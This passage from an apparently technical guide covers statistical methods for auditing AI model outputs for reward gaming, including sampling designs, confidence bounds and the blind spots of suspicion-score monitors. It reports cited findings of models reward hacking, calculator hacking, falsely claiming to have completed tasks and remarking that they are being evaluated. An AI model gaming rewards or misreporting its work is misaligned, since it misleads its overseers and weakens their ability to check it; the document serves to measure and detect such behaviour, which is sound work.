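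With 3,000 reviews for each model and an old rate of 1 in 5,000, the square-root formula gives 80% power only if the new model games its reward about 13 times as often as the old one. That figure is optimistic because the approximation is poor when the expected count is below one. The auditor would probably miss a doubling or tripling of the rate.

Small counts can also produce large ratios by chance. Hanley reprints a 1989 newspaper story reporting that children born near the nuclear station at Douglas Point, Ontario, had 3.5 times the normal rate of leukaemia. That ratio came from two cases where 0.57 were expected, and its 95% interval was 0.4 to 12.7. The story didn't mention until its last paragraph that the ratio near the Pickering station was 1.4, based on 18 cases, with a much narrower interval of 0.8 to 2.2.

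The rates that Williams and colleagues report for ChatGPT make some comparisons between models easy and others nearly impossible. Calculator hacking rose from 11.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 35.2 with GPT-5.4. By the square-root formula, about 58,000 replies from each model would give 80% power to detect that difference, far fewer than the roughly 200,000 and 700,000 conversations they sampled. False claims to have completed a task were much more common but barely changed, from 256.0 to 259.1 per 100,000. Detecting that difference would take about 43 million replies from each model.

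A sample large enough to establish that two rates differ can't show whether the new model or some other change caused the difference. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments, perhaps partly because system prompts and other settings changed.

### OpenAI's detectable-incidence threshold

Unfamiliar kinds of gaming are harder to detect, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for and one odd reply may not stand out. To address this, Williams and colleagues give a "detectable-incidence threshold", the lowest rate at which they could detect a new type of misalignment in GPT-5.4's traffic, of 1 in 35,000. They also preregistered their hypothesis that no new type would reach this threshold, recording it and the rules for testing it before they looked at the production data.

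They required ten occurrences, allowed for up to ten new types, and limited the familywise error (the chance of missing any type at or above the threshold) to 5%. Dividing that risk equally among the ten types, as in the Bonferroni correction, leaves 0.5% for each.

The threshold θ for N sampled items is then the rate at which a type would occur fewer than ten times with probability 0.5%:

P(Binomial(N, θ) < 10) = 0.005

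Because N is large and θ is small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and depends only on the expected count, λ = Nθ:

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

If λ = 20, the probability is 0.29% for exactly nine occurrences, 0.13% for eight, 0.05% for seven and 0.03% for six or fewer. These add up to 0.50%, so λ is 20 to within rounding. With about 700,000 sampled items, the threshold is 20/700,000, or 0.00286% (1 in 35,000).

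The threshold requires 20 expected occurrences because a type that averaged ten would fall short of ten almost half the time. It is also nearly seven times the 3/n bound for the same sample, mostly because of the ten required occurrences:

| Occurrences required | New types allowed for | Expected occurrences | Lowest detectable rate, N = 700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 in 234,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 1 in 132,000 |
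| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 1 in 44,600 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 1 in 35,000 |

An audit can still find a type whose rate is below the threshold. In 2.2 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, which is slightly below the threshold of 2.86. If that behaviour had been new, the sample would have contained about 15 cases on average, and at least ten with probability 94%. The audit would probably have found it, but the risk of missing it would have been well above the 0.5% allowed for each type.

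The audit found no new type, which supports the hypothesis only if its assumptions hold. The most doubtful assumption is that the search never misses a type with at least ten occurrences. Ten cases among 700,000 conversations is one in 70,000, and a search could easily overlook them or dismiss them as unrelated. If it missed such a type 10% of the time, the risk for a type at the threshold would be about 10% instead of 0.5%. Williams and colleagues have some evidence that the search works, since it would have found calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. They call this evidence limited because it comes from one relatively common behaviour. It is weak evidence that the search could recognise a pattern from ten examples.

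OpenAI gives a much lower limit in its summary of the work, saying that the method "can't be expected to measure" behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It doesn't explain the figure, but 200,000 is roughly the number of conversations sampled from each of the three earlier deployments. A behaviour that rare would occur once in such a sample on average, with a 37% chance of not occurring at all. In the larger GPT-5.4 sample, it would occur 3.5 times on average and have a 97% chance of occurring at least once, but the relative standard error would be 53%, and the chance of ten or more occurrences would be about 0.3%. The limit is therefore reasonable for seeing a known behaviour at least once, but too low for measuring its rate with any precision or for ruling out a new type.

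## Stratified sampling by suspicion score

Random sampling uses nearly all of a review budget on unflagged outputs, where gaming is rare. In the running example, 3,000 random reviews include only about 30 flagged outputs, although the flagged part of the log contains 160 of the 200 gamed ones. Stratified sampling lets an auditor review far more of the flagged outputs and still estimate the overall gaming rate without bias. The auditor samples the flagged and unflagged parts of the log at different known rates, then corrects for the difference when estimating the overall rate.

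### The procedure

The auditor computes the suspicion score of every output and uses fixed thresholds to divide the log into strata, groups that don't overlap and together contain every output. The auditor then reviews a random sample from each stratum and weights its gamed share by the stratum's share of the log:

p̂ = Σ Wₕ · xₕ/nₕ

Here Wₕ = Nₕ/N is stratum h's share of the log, nₕ is the number of outputs reviewed in that stratum, and xₕ is the number of those found to be gamed.

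*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator to measure how often language models answer correctly, with strata based on the confidence each model reports. That confidence is often badly calibrated, but this does not bias the estimate because the formula uses confidence only to form the strata. Likewise, a suspicion score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of gaming. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

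Suppose the auditor reviews 1,500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged outputs. On average, the flagged sample contains 24 gamed outputs and the unflagged sample contains 0.06. The raw gamed share, 24 in 3,000, is 0.8%, which is 40 times the true rate. If the unflagged sample is clean, the weighted estimate is

0.01 × 24/1,500 + 0.99 × 0/1,500 = 0.016%

Each find's weight is the number of outputs it represents. Flagged outputs have an inclusion probability of 15%, so each flagged find represents 6.7 outputs. For unflagged outputs the probability is about 0.15%, so each unflagged find represents 660.

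The correction for oversampling is easy to forget when the reviews began as a test of the detector. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, recommends checking automatic scanners with stratified samples, and reviewing non-detections where a scanner reports only positives. A stratified sample drawn for this purpose deliberately overrepresents suspicious cases, so its raw share of gamed cases does not estimate the share in deployment.

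### Better detection and a weaker upper bound

Reviewing 1,500 flagged entries makes the audit practically certain to find gaming. A random sample of 186 flagged entries is enough for 95% power, while sampling at random from the whole log would take about 15,000 reviews to reach the same power.

Stratifying, however, raises the upper bound on gaming. If the auditor finds no gaming in the 1,500 unflagged reviews, which happens in 94% of audits, up to 0.2% of the unflagged outputs could still be gamed. That is 1,975 outputs, or just under 0.2% of the log, before the auditor adds anything for the flagged stratum. A random sample of 3,000 with no gaming found gives a bound of 0.1%. The stratified bound is about twice as high because only half as many reviews go to the unflagged 99% of the log, where undetected gaming could be most extensive.

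A better allocation cannot avoid this. The unflagged stratum alone contributes about 0.99 × 3/n₀ to the bound, where n₀ is the number of unflagged outputs reviewed. That contribution is 0.099% even if all 3,000 reviews go to unflagged outputs. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a general version for filters that select items for review. To have a high chance of ruling out m missed items when there are none, an audit must inspect on the order of N₀/m of the N₀ items the filter excluded. This holds even if the audit adapts as it proceeds and labels every item the filter selected. In the running example, ruling out 200 gamed outputs in the unflagged stratum takes about 14,700 clean reviews.

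### Neyman allocation

If the goal is to measure the rate, the auditor can choose the allocation that minimises the variance of the estimate:

Var(p̂) = Σ Wₕ² · (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) · Sₕ²/nₕ

Here pₕ is the stratum's gaming rate, and Sₕ² is the variance of the labels within the stratum, approximately pₕ(1 − pₕ). The factor in brackets is the finite-population correction, which is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the stratum.

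Without that factor, the variance is a sum of terms aₕ/nₕ, where aₕ = Wₕ²Sₕ². One more review in a stratum lowers its term by about aₕ/nₕ². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review between them would lower the total. At the best allocation the reductions are therefore equal, which makes nₕ proportional to √aₕ:

nₕ = n · WₕSₕ / Σ WₖSₖ

This is called Neyman allocation. In the running example, WₕSₕ is 0.00125 for the flagged stratum and 0.00629 for the unflagged one, so about 500 reviews should go to flagged outputs and 2,500 to unflagged ones. When gaming is rare, Sₕ is close to √pₕ, so the best sampling rate for a stratum is roughly proportional to the square root of its gaming rate. Flagged outputs are 396 times as likely to be gamed as unflagged ones, so the auditor should sample them at about 20 times the rate.

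| Reviews (flagged / unflagged) | Gamed outputs found, on average | Standard error of the estimated rate | Contribution of a clean unflagged sample to the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at random from the log | 0.6 | 0.0258% | 0.100% for the whole log, if clean |
| 30 / 2,970 (proportional to size) | 0.6 | 0.0257% | 0.100% |
| 500 / 2,500 (Neyman) | 8.1 | 0.0138% | 0.119% |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 24.1 | 0.0166% | 0.198% |
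| 2,500 / 500 | 40.0 | 0.0283% | 0.591% |
| 3,000 / 0 | 48.0 | cannot be estimated | no bound |

With 3,000 reviews, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by a factor of about 3.5 compared with random sampling, which is equivalent to reviewing 10,500 random outputs. The standard error is still 69% of the true rate. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size gains almost nothing over random sampling, and putting 2,500 of the reviews into flagged outputs gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the score.

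Equal allocation is much better than proportional allocation in the running example, but Choi and colleagues found the reverse. They simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which the model was right 80.54% of the time. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 points with proportional allocation and 2.41 points with Neyman allocation. Proportional allocation did well because nearly one answer in five was wrong and most answers fell into a few large strata, which equal allocation undersampled. The estimator and the Neyman formula still apply when gaming is rare, but proportional allocation no longer performs well.

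Their method for finding the Neyman allocation doesn't work well here either. The formula requires the rates that the audit is supposed to measure, so they first estimate them from a pilot sample of ten outputs per stratum. They add half an error and half a correct answer to each stratum's counts so that no estimated variance is zero. In the running example, neither pilot sample would contain any gaming about 85% of the time. Both strata would then have the same estimated gaming rate, 0.5/11 or 4.5%, and the remaining reviews would be allocated in proportion to stratum size, almost entirely to unflagged outputs.

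A rough guess from an earlier audit is more useful than such a pilot, even if it isn't accurate. If the auditor assumed that flagged outputs were 100 times as likely to be gamed, instead of 396 times, the formula would assign them 275 reviews. The variance would still be 3.3 times smaller than with random sampling.

### An unbiased estimate that usually reads low

Under Neyman allocation, reviewers find no gaming among the 2,500 unflagged outputs they check in nine audits out of ten. The estimates from those audits average 0.016%, because they account for only the 160 gamed outputs that were flagged. In most of the remaining audits, reviewers find one unflagged case, which counts as 396 gamed outputs and raises the estimate to about 0.056%, nearly three times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased, because its average over all audits is exactly the true rate of 0.02%, but about 65% of audits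 underestimate that rate.

As with a clean random sample, the usual error bar doesn't account for gamed outputs that the unflagged sample missed, because a clean sample adds nothing to its width. With eight gamed outputs in the flagged sample, the 95% interval is 0.016% plus or minus 0.011 percentage points. If the unflagged stratum held 400 gamed outputs instead of 40, its sample would still be clean in 36% of audits. The upper limit in those audits would typically be near 0.027%, about half the true rate of 0.056%.

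In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) measured this kind of failure in estimates of recall, the share of relevant documents that a search retrieves. In simulations modelled on legal searches, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. For one team in the 2009 round of TREC, an evaluation programme for search systems, the normal interval ran from 48.5% to 107%, though recall can't exceed 100%. Webber recommends a Bayesian method that treats each stratum as a finite population. It reached 95% average coverage in the simulations, but this doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for every true rate.

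### Combining the strata's upper bounds

To get a guaranteed bound on the overall rate, the auditor can divide the 5% risk of error between the strata, as in the Bonferroni correction. The auditor then computes an exact bound for each stratum and adds the bounds, weighted by stratum size. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the risk in the same way to certify several filters at once.

In the audit with 1,500 reviews per stratum, reviewers found 24 cases of gaming among flagged outputs and none among unflagged ones. If the 5% risk of error is split equally between the strata, the upper bounds on the gaming rate are about 2.4% for flagged outputs and 0.246% for unflagged ones. Weighted by each stratum's share of outputs, these contribute 0.024% and 0.243%, for a total of 0.27%. Nearly all of the total comes from the unflagged stratum, so giving that stratum more of the risk lowers the overall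 bound. With 4.5% for the unflagged stratum and 0.5% for the flagged one, the total falls to 0.23%. The auditor must choose the split before seeing the labels.

Under the Neyman allocation, finding eight gamed outputs in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged sample gives a combined upper bound of 0.16%, using the same unequal division. A random sample of 3,000 would give a bound of 0.10% if it contained no gamed outputs and 0.158% if it contained one, and one of these two results occurs about 88% of the time. The stratified audit therefore has much lower variance, but its upper bound is usually no lower.

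Simpler ways of combining the strata don't provide the stated confidence. Adding two ordinary 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence. Reporting only the bound for the unflagged stratum omits the flagged stratum, where the auditor found most of the gaming.

### When the score misses the gaming

The gain in detection depends on the score putting at least some gamed outputs in the flagged stratum. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested what happens when the score puts none there. Its auditor repeats selected training steps to check whether a company paid to fine-tune a language model followed the agreed procedure. The auditor ranks the steps by unusual changes in the training loss and unusually sized updates. It uses about 80% of its checks on the most anomalous 15% of steps, until those run out, and draws the rest at random from all the remaining steps.

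The researchers planted deviations in training runs of 100 steps and calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of selecting a deviation.

| Planted deviations | Number in the top 15% | Checks, uniform sampling | Checks, stratified sampling | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps with a raised learning rate | 2 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| 10 steps with a raised learning rate | 5 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
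| 5 skipped updates | 0 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

For the skipped updates, the sampler finds nothing in the 15 most anomalous steps and then needs another 31 checks elsewhere. Xia and colleagues set these budgets using the known positions of the deviations, so an auditor in deployment could not have known which of the three rows applied. They timed the audits on an honest training run, so early detection could not shorten any of them.

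These deviations made up 5% or 10% of the steps, so the exact savings are a poor guide to gaming at 1 in 5,000. A good score can save far more reviews at that rate, as in the drop from 15,000 to 186. The penalty for a bad score still applies. If all 200 gamed outputs in the running example were unflagged, an audit with 1,500 reviews per stratum would have 26% power, compared with 45% for 3,000 random reviews. Keeping half the budget in the unflagged stratum limits this penalty, because even a useless score then requires at most about twice as many reviews as random sampling.

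### Reviewing only flagged outputs

Many audits review only what a filter flags. If the auditor uses all 3,000 reviews on a random sample of the 10,000 flagged outputs and finds 48 gamed, the log certainly contains at least 48 gamed outputs. The exact lower bound on the gaming rate among flagged outputs is about 1.24%, which raises that minimum to roughly 124 with 95% confidence. Reviewing all the flagged outputs would show that 160 are gamed.

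Reviewing only flagged outputs cannot give a useful upper bound on the gaming rate, however many are reviewed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing any log with a second one that has the same flagged outputs and labels, but in which every unflagged output is gamed. The auditor gets identical evidence from both logs and must report the same bound. To be valid for the second log, that bound has to allow for the entire unflagged stratum being gamed, which is 99% of the outputs in the running example.

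A published rate based on flagged outputs is a minimum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. METR had a language model flag suspicious runs, then reviewed those by hand, and notes that it may have missed some instances.

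### Two filters and capture-recapture

For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores, METR used a second filter alongside its language-model monitor. This filter flagged suspiciously high scores, which successful cheating can produce. METR applied both methods to a collection of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods caught two real hacks. The monitor alone caught two others, and the high-score rule alone caught one.

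Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a new catch carries marks. Here, the high-score rule found three hacks, of which the monitor had also found two. If the monitor finds two-thirds of all hacks, its four finds imply a total of six. In general, the capture-recapture estimate is

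total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 4 × 3 / 2 = 6

Five different hacks are already known, so the estimate implies that both filters missed a sixth. With such small numbers, a single detection can change the estimate. If the high-score rule had missed one of the two shared hacks, the estimate would have been 4 × 2 / 1 = 8. If the monitor had found all three of the rule's hacks, the estimate would have been 5.

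To estimate the number of undetected hacks from the detected ones, the calculation must assume that the filters are independent, meaning that the monitor is equally likely to find a hack whether or not the high-score rule finds it. This assumption is doubtful if blatant hacks are easy for both filters to find. Suppose a collection contains 50 blatant hacks and 50 subtle ones, and each filter has a 90% chance of finding each blatant hack and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each filter finds 50 hacks, about 41 of which the other filter also finds. The estimated total is then 50 × 50/41, or about 61, when the true total is 100.

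Whether a hack worked can also make detections by the monitor and the high-score rule dependent. When METR read every run in three task families where the high-score rule had found hacking, it found far more cases, many of them failed attempts that could not have produced a high score. Missing these attempts would not distort the estimate if the monitor found failed and successful hacks equally often, but if it finds successful ones more easily, the estimate of six is too low. METR did not estimate a total from the comparison and concluded only that its count "may be a significant underestimate".

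### Elusion tests

Lawyers have a more direct way to check what a filter missed. In large lawsuits they may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones, and they use software to decide which documents people should read. In an elusion test, they review a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. The sample gives an estimate of elusion, the share of these discarded documents that are relevant. Multiplying that share by the number of discarded documents gives an estimate of how many relevant ones the search missed. According to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, elusion tests are joining or replacing samples of the whole collection, partly because sampling the whole collection becomes burdensome when few documents are relevant.

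In a reward-gaming audit, the discard pile is the set of unflagged outputs. OpenAI ran METR's hacking classifier on 2,752 of its past queries to o3, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring instances and ten random ones from the rest. This was enough for METR to check whether the model's reasoning revealed its hacking. It would have been a very weak elusion test, because ten clean instances would not rule out about 700 hacks among the 2,737 instances outside the top 15.

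Even a conventional elusion sample is small for rare events. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal review on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. In the running example, two percent of the unflagged stratum is 19,800 outputs, but the stratum contains only 40 gamed ones. If all 2,399 sampled outputs were clean, the exact bound would be tighter but would still allow about 1,235 gamed outputs in the stratum. Since the flagged stratum holds 160 gamed outputs, the score might have flagged only 11% of the gaming.

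A clean elusion sample can therefore be very misleading about the filter. Webber points out that it gives an estimated recall of 100%, and that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to use small samples, which are less likely to include a missed document. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it does not retrieve, so its recall is 25%. With samples of 100 from each group, the estimates average 31%, and about one audit in twenty reports perfect recall. The recall estimate is biased even though the estimated count in each group is unbiased, because recall is a ratio of such counts.

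ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* also warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already marked as relevant or irrelevant. In an audit for reward gaming, these would include flagged outputs that a reviewer passed as clean, since the reviewer may have missed gaming there too.

An elusion test becomes unreliable if a team repeats it until it passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common rule called "accept on zero", under which a review stops if the elusion sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise, the team uses the sample to retrain the software, continues the review and tests again. Suppose 0.1% of unflagged outputs are gamed and each test uses 1,500 reviews. A single test has a 22% chance of finding no gamed outputs. If retraining achieves nothing,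 there is a 72% chance that at least one of five tests will find none.

The test also loses its guarantee if the auditor uses the same labels to improve the filter and to certify it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow unlimited exploration while designing a filter, but require the auditor to fix the filter and the audit rule before anyone examines the labels that will certify them. An auditor who finds a gamed output in the unflagged sample and adjusts the suspicion score to flag similar cases can't use that sample to bound what the new score misses. The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh random sample from the new unflagged stratum.

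## Weighted sampling from logged outputs

Dividing outputs into two strata uses very little of the information in a suspicion score, because an output just above the threshold has the same chance of review as the most suspicious one. Weighted sampling instead gives each output its own inclusion probability, which rises with its score. To correct for oversampling suspicious outputs, the auditor counts each find as 1 divided by its inclusion probability.

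### Dividing by the inclusion probability

The auditor first gives each output j a sampling weight wⱼ, which in the simplest design is the suspicion score itself. For a budget of n reviews, the inclusion probability is

πⱼ = n · wⱼ / Σ wₖ

and the auditor reviews every output for which this reaches 1. A random number for each of the others decides whether it joins the sample, so the total number of reviews varies slightly around n. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952, then estimates the number of gamed outputs in the log as

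Ĝ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

The sum runs over the reviewed outputs, and yᵢ is 1 for a gamed output and 0 for a clean one. Dividing Ĝ by the size of the log, N, estimates the gaming rate. The factor 1/πⱼ is the output's importance weight, the number of logged outputs it represents. The estimator is unbiased because a gamed output adds 1/πⱼ with probability πⱼ and 0 otherwise, so it adds 1 on average.

In an example log of four outputs, the budget is two reviews and the scores add up to 2, so each output's inclusion probability equals its score.

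| Output | Score and inclusion probability | Gamed | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | yes | 1.25 |
| B | 0.6 | no | 1.67 |
| C | 0.4 | yes | 2.5 |
| D | 0.2 | no | 5 |

The audit finds 1.2 gamed outputs on average in two reviews, which suggests a gaming rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%. The weighted estimate depends only on whether A and C are in the sample:

| Gamed outputs in the sample | Probability | Estimated number in the log |
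|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12% | 0 |
| A only | 48% | 1.25 |
| C only | 8% | 2.5 |
| A and C | 32% | 3.75 |

Multiplying each estimate by its probability and adding the results gives 2, the true number. No single audit can produce that answer, though.

The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is for sampling with replacement, where the auditor makes n separate draws and may draw the same output twice. If each draw selects output j with probability pⱼ, the estimate is

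Ĝ = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

With two draws from the same log, the probabilities on each draw are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Drawing A and C gives (1/0.4 + 1/0.2)/2 = 3.75, as before. Drawing A twice gives 2.5, because Hansen-Hurwitz counts both draws. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* compares Hansen-Hurwitz with Horvitz-Thompson, which ignores repeats, on every possible sample of two draws from three farms. Both average 42, the true wheat harvest, but the variance is 35 for Hansen-Hurwitz and 146 for Horvitz-Thompson. When repeats are rare, πⱼ is close to n · pⱼ and the two estimators nearly agree.

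### One unflagged find and a hundred flagged ones

Suppose every flagged output in the log of one million has a score of 0.5 and every unflagged one has 0.005, so the scores add up to 9,950. With 3,000 reviews, a flagged output has an inclusion probability of 15.1% and an importance weight of 6.6, while an unflagged output has 0.151% and 663. Each case of reward gaming found among the unflagged outputs therefore counts as much as 100 found among the flagged ones.

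This design is nearly the same as reviewing 1,500 outputs per stratum, so most audits again estimate a rate of about 0.016%, based on about 24 flagged gamed outputs. In about 6% of audits, the sample also includes one unflagged gamed output, which raises the estimate to 0.082%, four times the true rate.

Kish's effective sample size is a common measure of how uneven the importance weights are. If aᵢ is the importance weight of the ith reviewed output, then

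effective sample size = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²

When all weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of reviews. If 99 outputs have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 4, because the one heavy output largely determines any weighted average over the sample. The formula uses no labels, so an auditor can predict the effective sample size from the scores before reviewing anything. In the running example, 3,000 reviews have an effective sample size of 1,523.

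Kish's effective sample size would describe the audit's precision if gaming were unrelated to the importance weights. A useful score puts most gaming where the weights are small, so the estimate can be more precise than one from 3,000 random reviews, even though the effective sample size is below 3,000. The standard error here is 0.0166%, compared with 0.0258% for a random sample.

### Pinterest's daily samples

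Pinterest has used weighted sampling in production for over a year to measure the prevalence of content that violates its policies. This problem is similar to detecting reward gaming because violations are rare and labels are costly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content, so an item with a thousand views counts a thousand times as much as an item with one. In an audit of model outputs, each output would normally count once.

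Pinterest computes the sampling weight of item j from its number of views, Cⱼ, and a risk score, sⱼ, supplied by its safety models:

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν · (sⱼ^γ + ε)

The exponent ν controls how strongly views affect selection, and γ does the same for the score. Setting both to 0 gives every item the same chance. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production, so an item's chance is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its score. The floor, ε, is a small positive number that keeps every item's chance above zero. Items without a score receive a substitute score, such as the day's median.

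A day's log can contain tens of millions of items, and Pinterest selects from them in one pass by weighted reservoir sampling. For each item, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes a key:

key = −ln(U) / w

The program keeps the m items with the smallest keys, where m is the number of labels the budget allows. A higher weight makes a small key more likely. With U = 0.5, an item of weight 1 has a key of 0.69, and an item of weight 100 has a key of 0.0069. The program needs to hold only m items in memory. It also stores τ, the largest key in the final sample, because the inclusion probability of an item with weight w is approximately 1 − e^(−wτ).

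Dobi and colleagues estimate prevalence with a ratio. Written for draws with replacement, it is

θ̂ = Σ (Cᵢyᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ/pᵢ)

The numerator estimates the views of violating items, and the denominator estimates all views. The same sample can give a separate estimate for each country or part of the site if Pinterest has stored each sampled item's views in that segment. An auditor could also break down a gaming rate by type of task, but with 24 finds, most of those estimates would be very imprecise.

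Sampling by score as well as views multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so readers can't calculate the gain in precision from these factors.

### Choosing the score exponent

To set up a new metric, Dobi and colleagues first choose the smallest weekly change they need to detect and guess the base rate. From these they calculate the required width of the confidence interval and the effective sample size needed to achieve it. They start with ν = 1 and ε below the lowest observed score, then run pilots with γ = 0 and γ = 1 for a few days. They then raise γ only until the sample contains enough violations, checking that the effective sample size stays above its target. They can also lower ν if a few items with very many views dominate.

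This procedure suits Pinterest, which uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day per policy area, but it needs changes for an audit with 3,000 human reviews. To measure a rate of 1 in 5,000 to within half its value, Pinterest's formula requires an effective sample size of about 77,000. Kish's effective sample size can never exceed the number of reviews, so no choice of γ would meet the target.

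They tested γ on an artificial population of 300,000 items with a true prevalence of 0.482%, drawing 500 samples of 10,000 items at each setting. Violating items scored 0.8 on average, and the others scored 0.2.

| Score exponent γ | Violating share of the sample | Effective sample size divided by reviews | Width of the 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1 |
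| 2 | about 5% | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.01 | 2.9 |

At γ = 4, one in five sampled items is a violation, but the interval is wider than with no score. Dobi and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme importance weights. Most of those weights must belong to clean items with scores near zero, which enter the denominator of the ratio. An auditor who knows the size of the log can divide by that instead and avoid this part of the error. The score distributions in the simulation imply that, with a known denominator, the interval at γ = 4 would be less than half as wide as at γ = 1.

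That would be a poor reason to use γ = 4 in a gaming audit. Violating items in the simulation almost never had very low scores, whereas a fifth of the gamed outputs in the running example do. The next table applies different exponents to the example's log, using the log's known size as the denominator.

| Score exponent γ | Reviews (flagged / unflagged) | Gamed outputs found, on average | Flagged finds equal to one unflagged find | Kish's effective sample size | Standard error of the rate |
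|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 / 2,970 | 0.6 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.0258% |
| 0.5 | 275 / 2,725 | 4.5 | 10 | 2,777 | 0.0142% |
| 1 | 1,508 / 1,492 | 24.2 | 100 | 1,523 | 0.0166% |
| 2 | 2,971 / 29 | 47.5 | 10,000 | 30 | 0.116% |

Squaring the score nearly doubles the number of finds but makes the standard error seven times as large. Of these settings, γ = 0.5 is the best. If a score is a true probability of gaming, its square root is the best sampling weight, for the same reason that Neyman allocation samples a rare stratum in proportion to the square root of its gaming rate. A score on another scale may need a different exponent, and an auditor with few labels can't estimate that exponent well. If the aim is to measure the rate, starting at 0.5 is safer than starting at 1, though it produces fewer finds.

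Dobi and colleagues also made the score less accurate while keeping γ = 1. With the worst score they tried, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence on average, but the interval became 63% wider. The effective sample size rose slightly, from 43% to 49% of the number of reviews, while the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Pinterest therefore monitors the number of violations found as well as the effective sample size.

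### Outputs with no chance of selection

A gamed output with an inclusion probability of zero contributes nothing to the average estimate, however many reviews the auditor makes. Suppose the scoring program fails on very long agent runs and gives them a score of zero, and 50 of the 200 gamed outputs are in those runs. The estimates will then average 0.015% instead of 0.02%, and the sample will contain no sign of the error.

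Financial auditors who select invoices or accounts with probability proportional to recorded value never select items recorded at zero, so the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* recommends examining those items separately. An auditor of model outputs can avoid the same problem by putting unscored outputs in their own stratum or by setting a minimum selection probability.

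A tiny floor makes the estimator unbiased but not useful. Dobi and colleagues use ε = 0.000001 in their simulations. In the running example, that floor would give an output with a score of zero an importance weight of 3.3 million. The auditor would almost certainly never draw that output, but if they did and found it was gamed, the estimated number of gamed outputs would be more than three times the size of the log.

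The statistician Debabrata Basu ridiculed this kind of estimate in a 1971 story, *The Circus Example*. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, who is of average size, and multiplying by 50. His statistician insists on choosing the elephant at random, with a 99% chance of Sambo and a small equal chance of each of the others. If they draw Sambo, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the total is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If they draw Jumbo, the biggest elephant, it is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator is unbiased, but every estimate it can produce is far too low or far too high. The ratio form used by Pinterest would instead multiply the weight of whichever elephant they drew by 50, as the owner planned to do with Sambo. It also keeps an estimated gaming rate from exceeding 100%.

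### Gamed outputs with very low scores

A gamed output with a score just above zero can also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose one of the 40 unflagged gamed outputs has a score of 0.0001 instead of 0.005. Its inclusion probability is about 1 in 33,000, so nearly every audit misses it. If an audit does draw it, it adds 3.3 percentage points to the estimate, 166 times the true rate. This one output among the 200 gamed ones more than doubles the variance and raises the standard error from 0.0166% to 0.0245%.

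A larger floor prevents most of the damage. Adding 0.002 to every score caps any output's importance weight at about 2,000. This change moves roughly 250 reviews from flagged to unflagged outputs and reduces the standard error to 0.0159%, even with the low-scoring gamed output in the log.

When a heavily weighted find appears, the auditor should recheck its label before accepting the estimate. Pinterest sends policy experts the violations that most influence an unusual result. Discarding the find because it looks implausible would bias the estimator, which is correct on average only if the rare high estimates are kept.

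### Lost or altered probabilities

Correcting for weighted sampling requires each reviewed output's inclusion probability at the time the auditor drew the sample. If a team saves only the reviewed outputs and their labels, it can't recover the gaming rate later.

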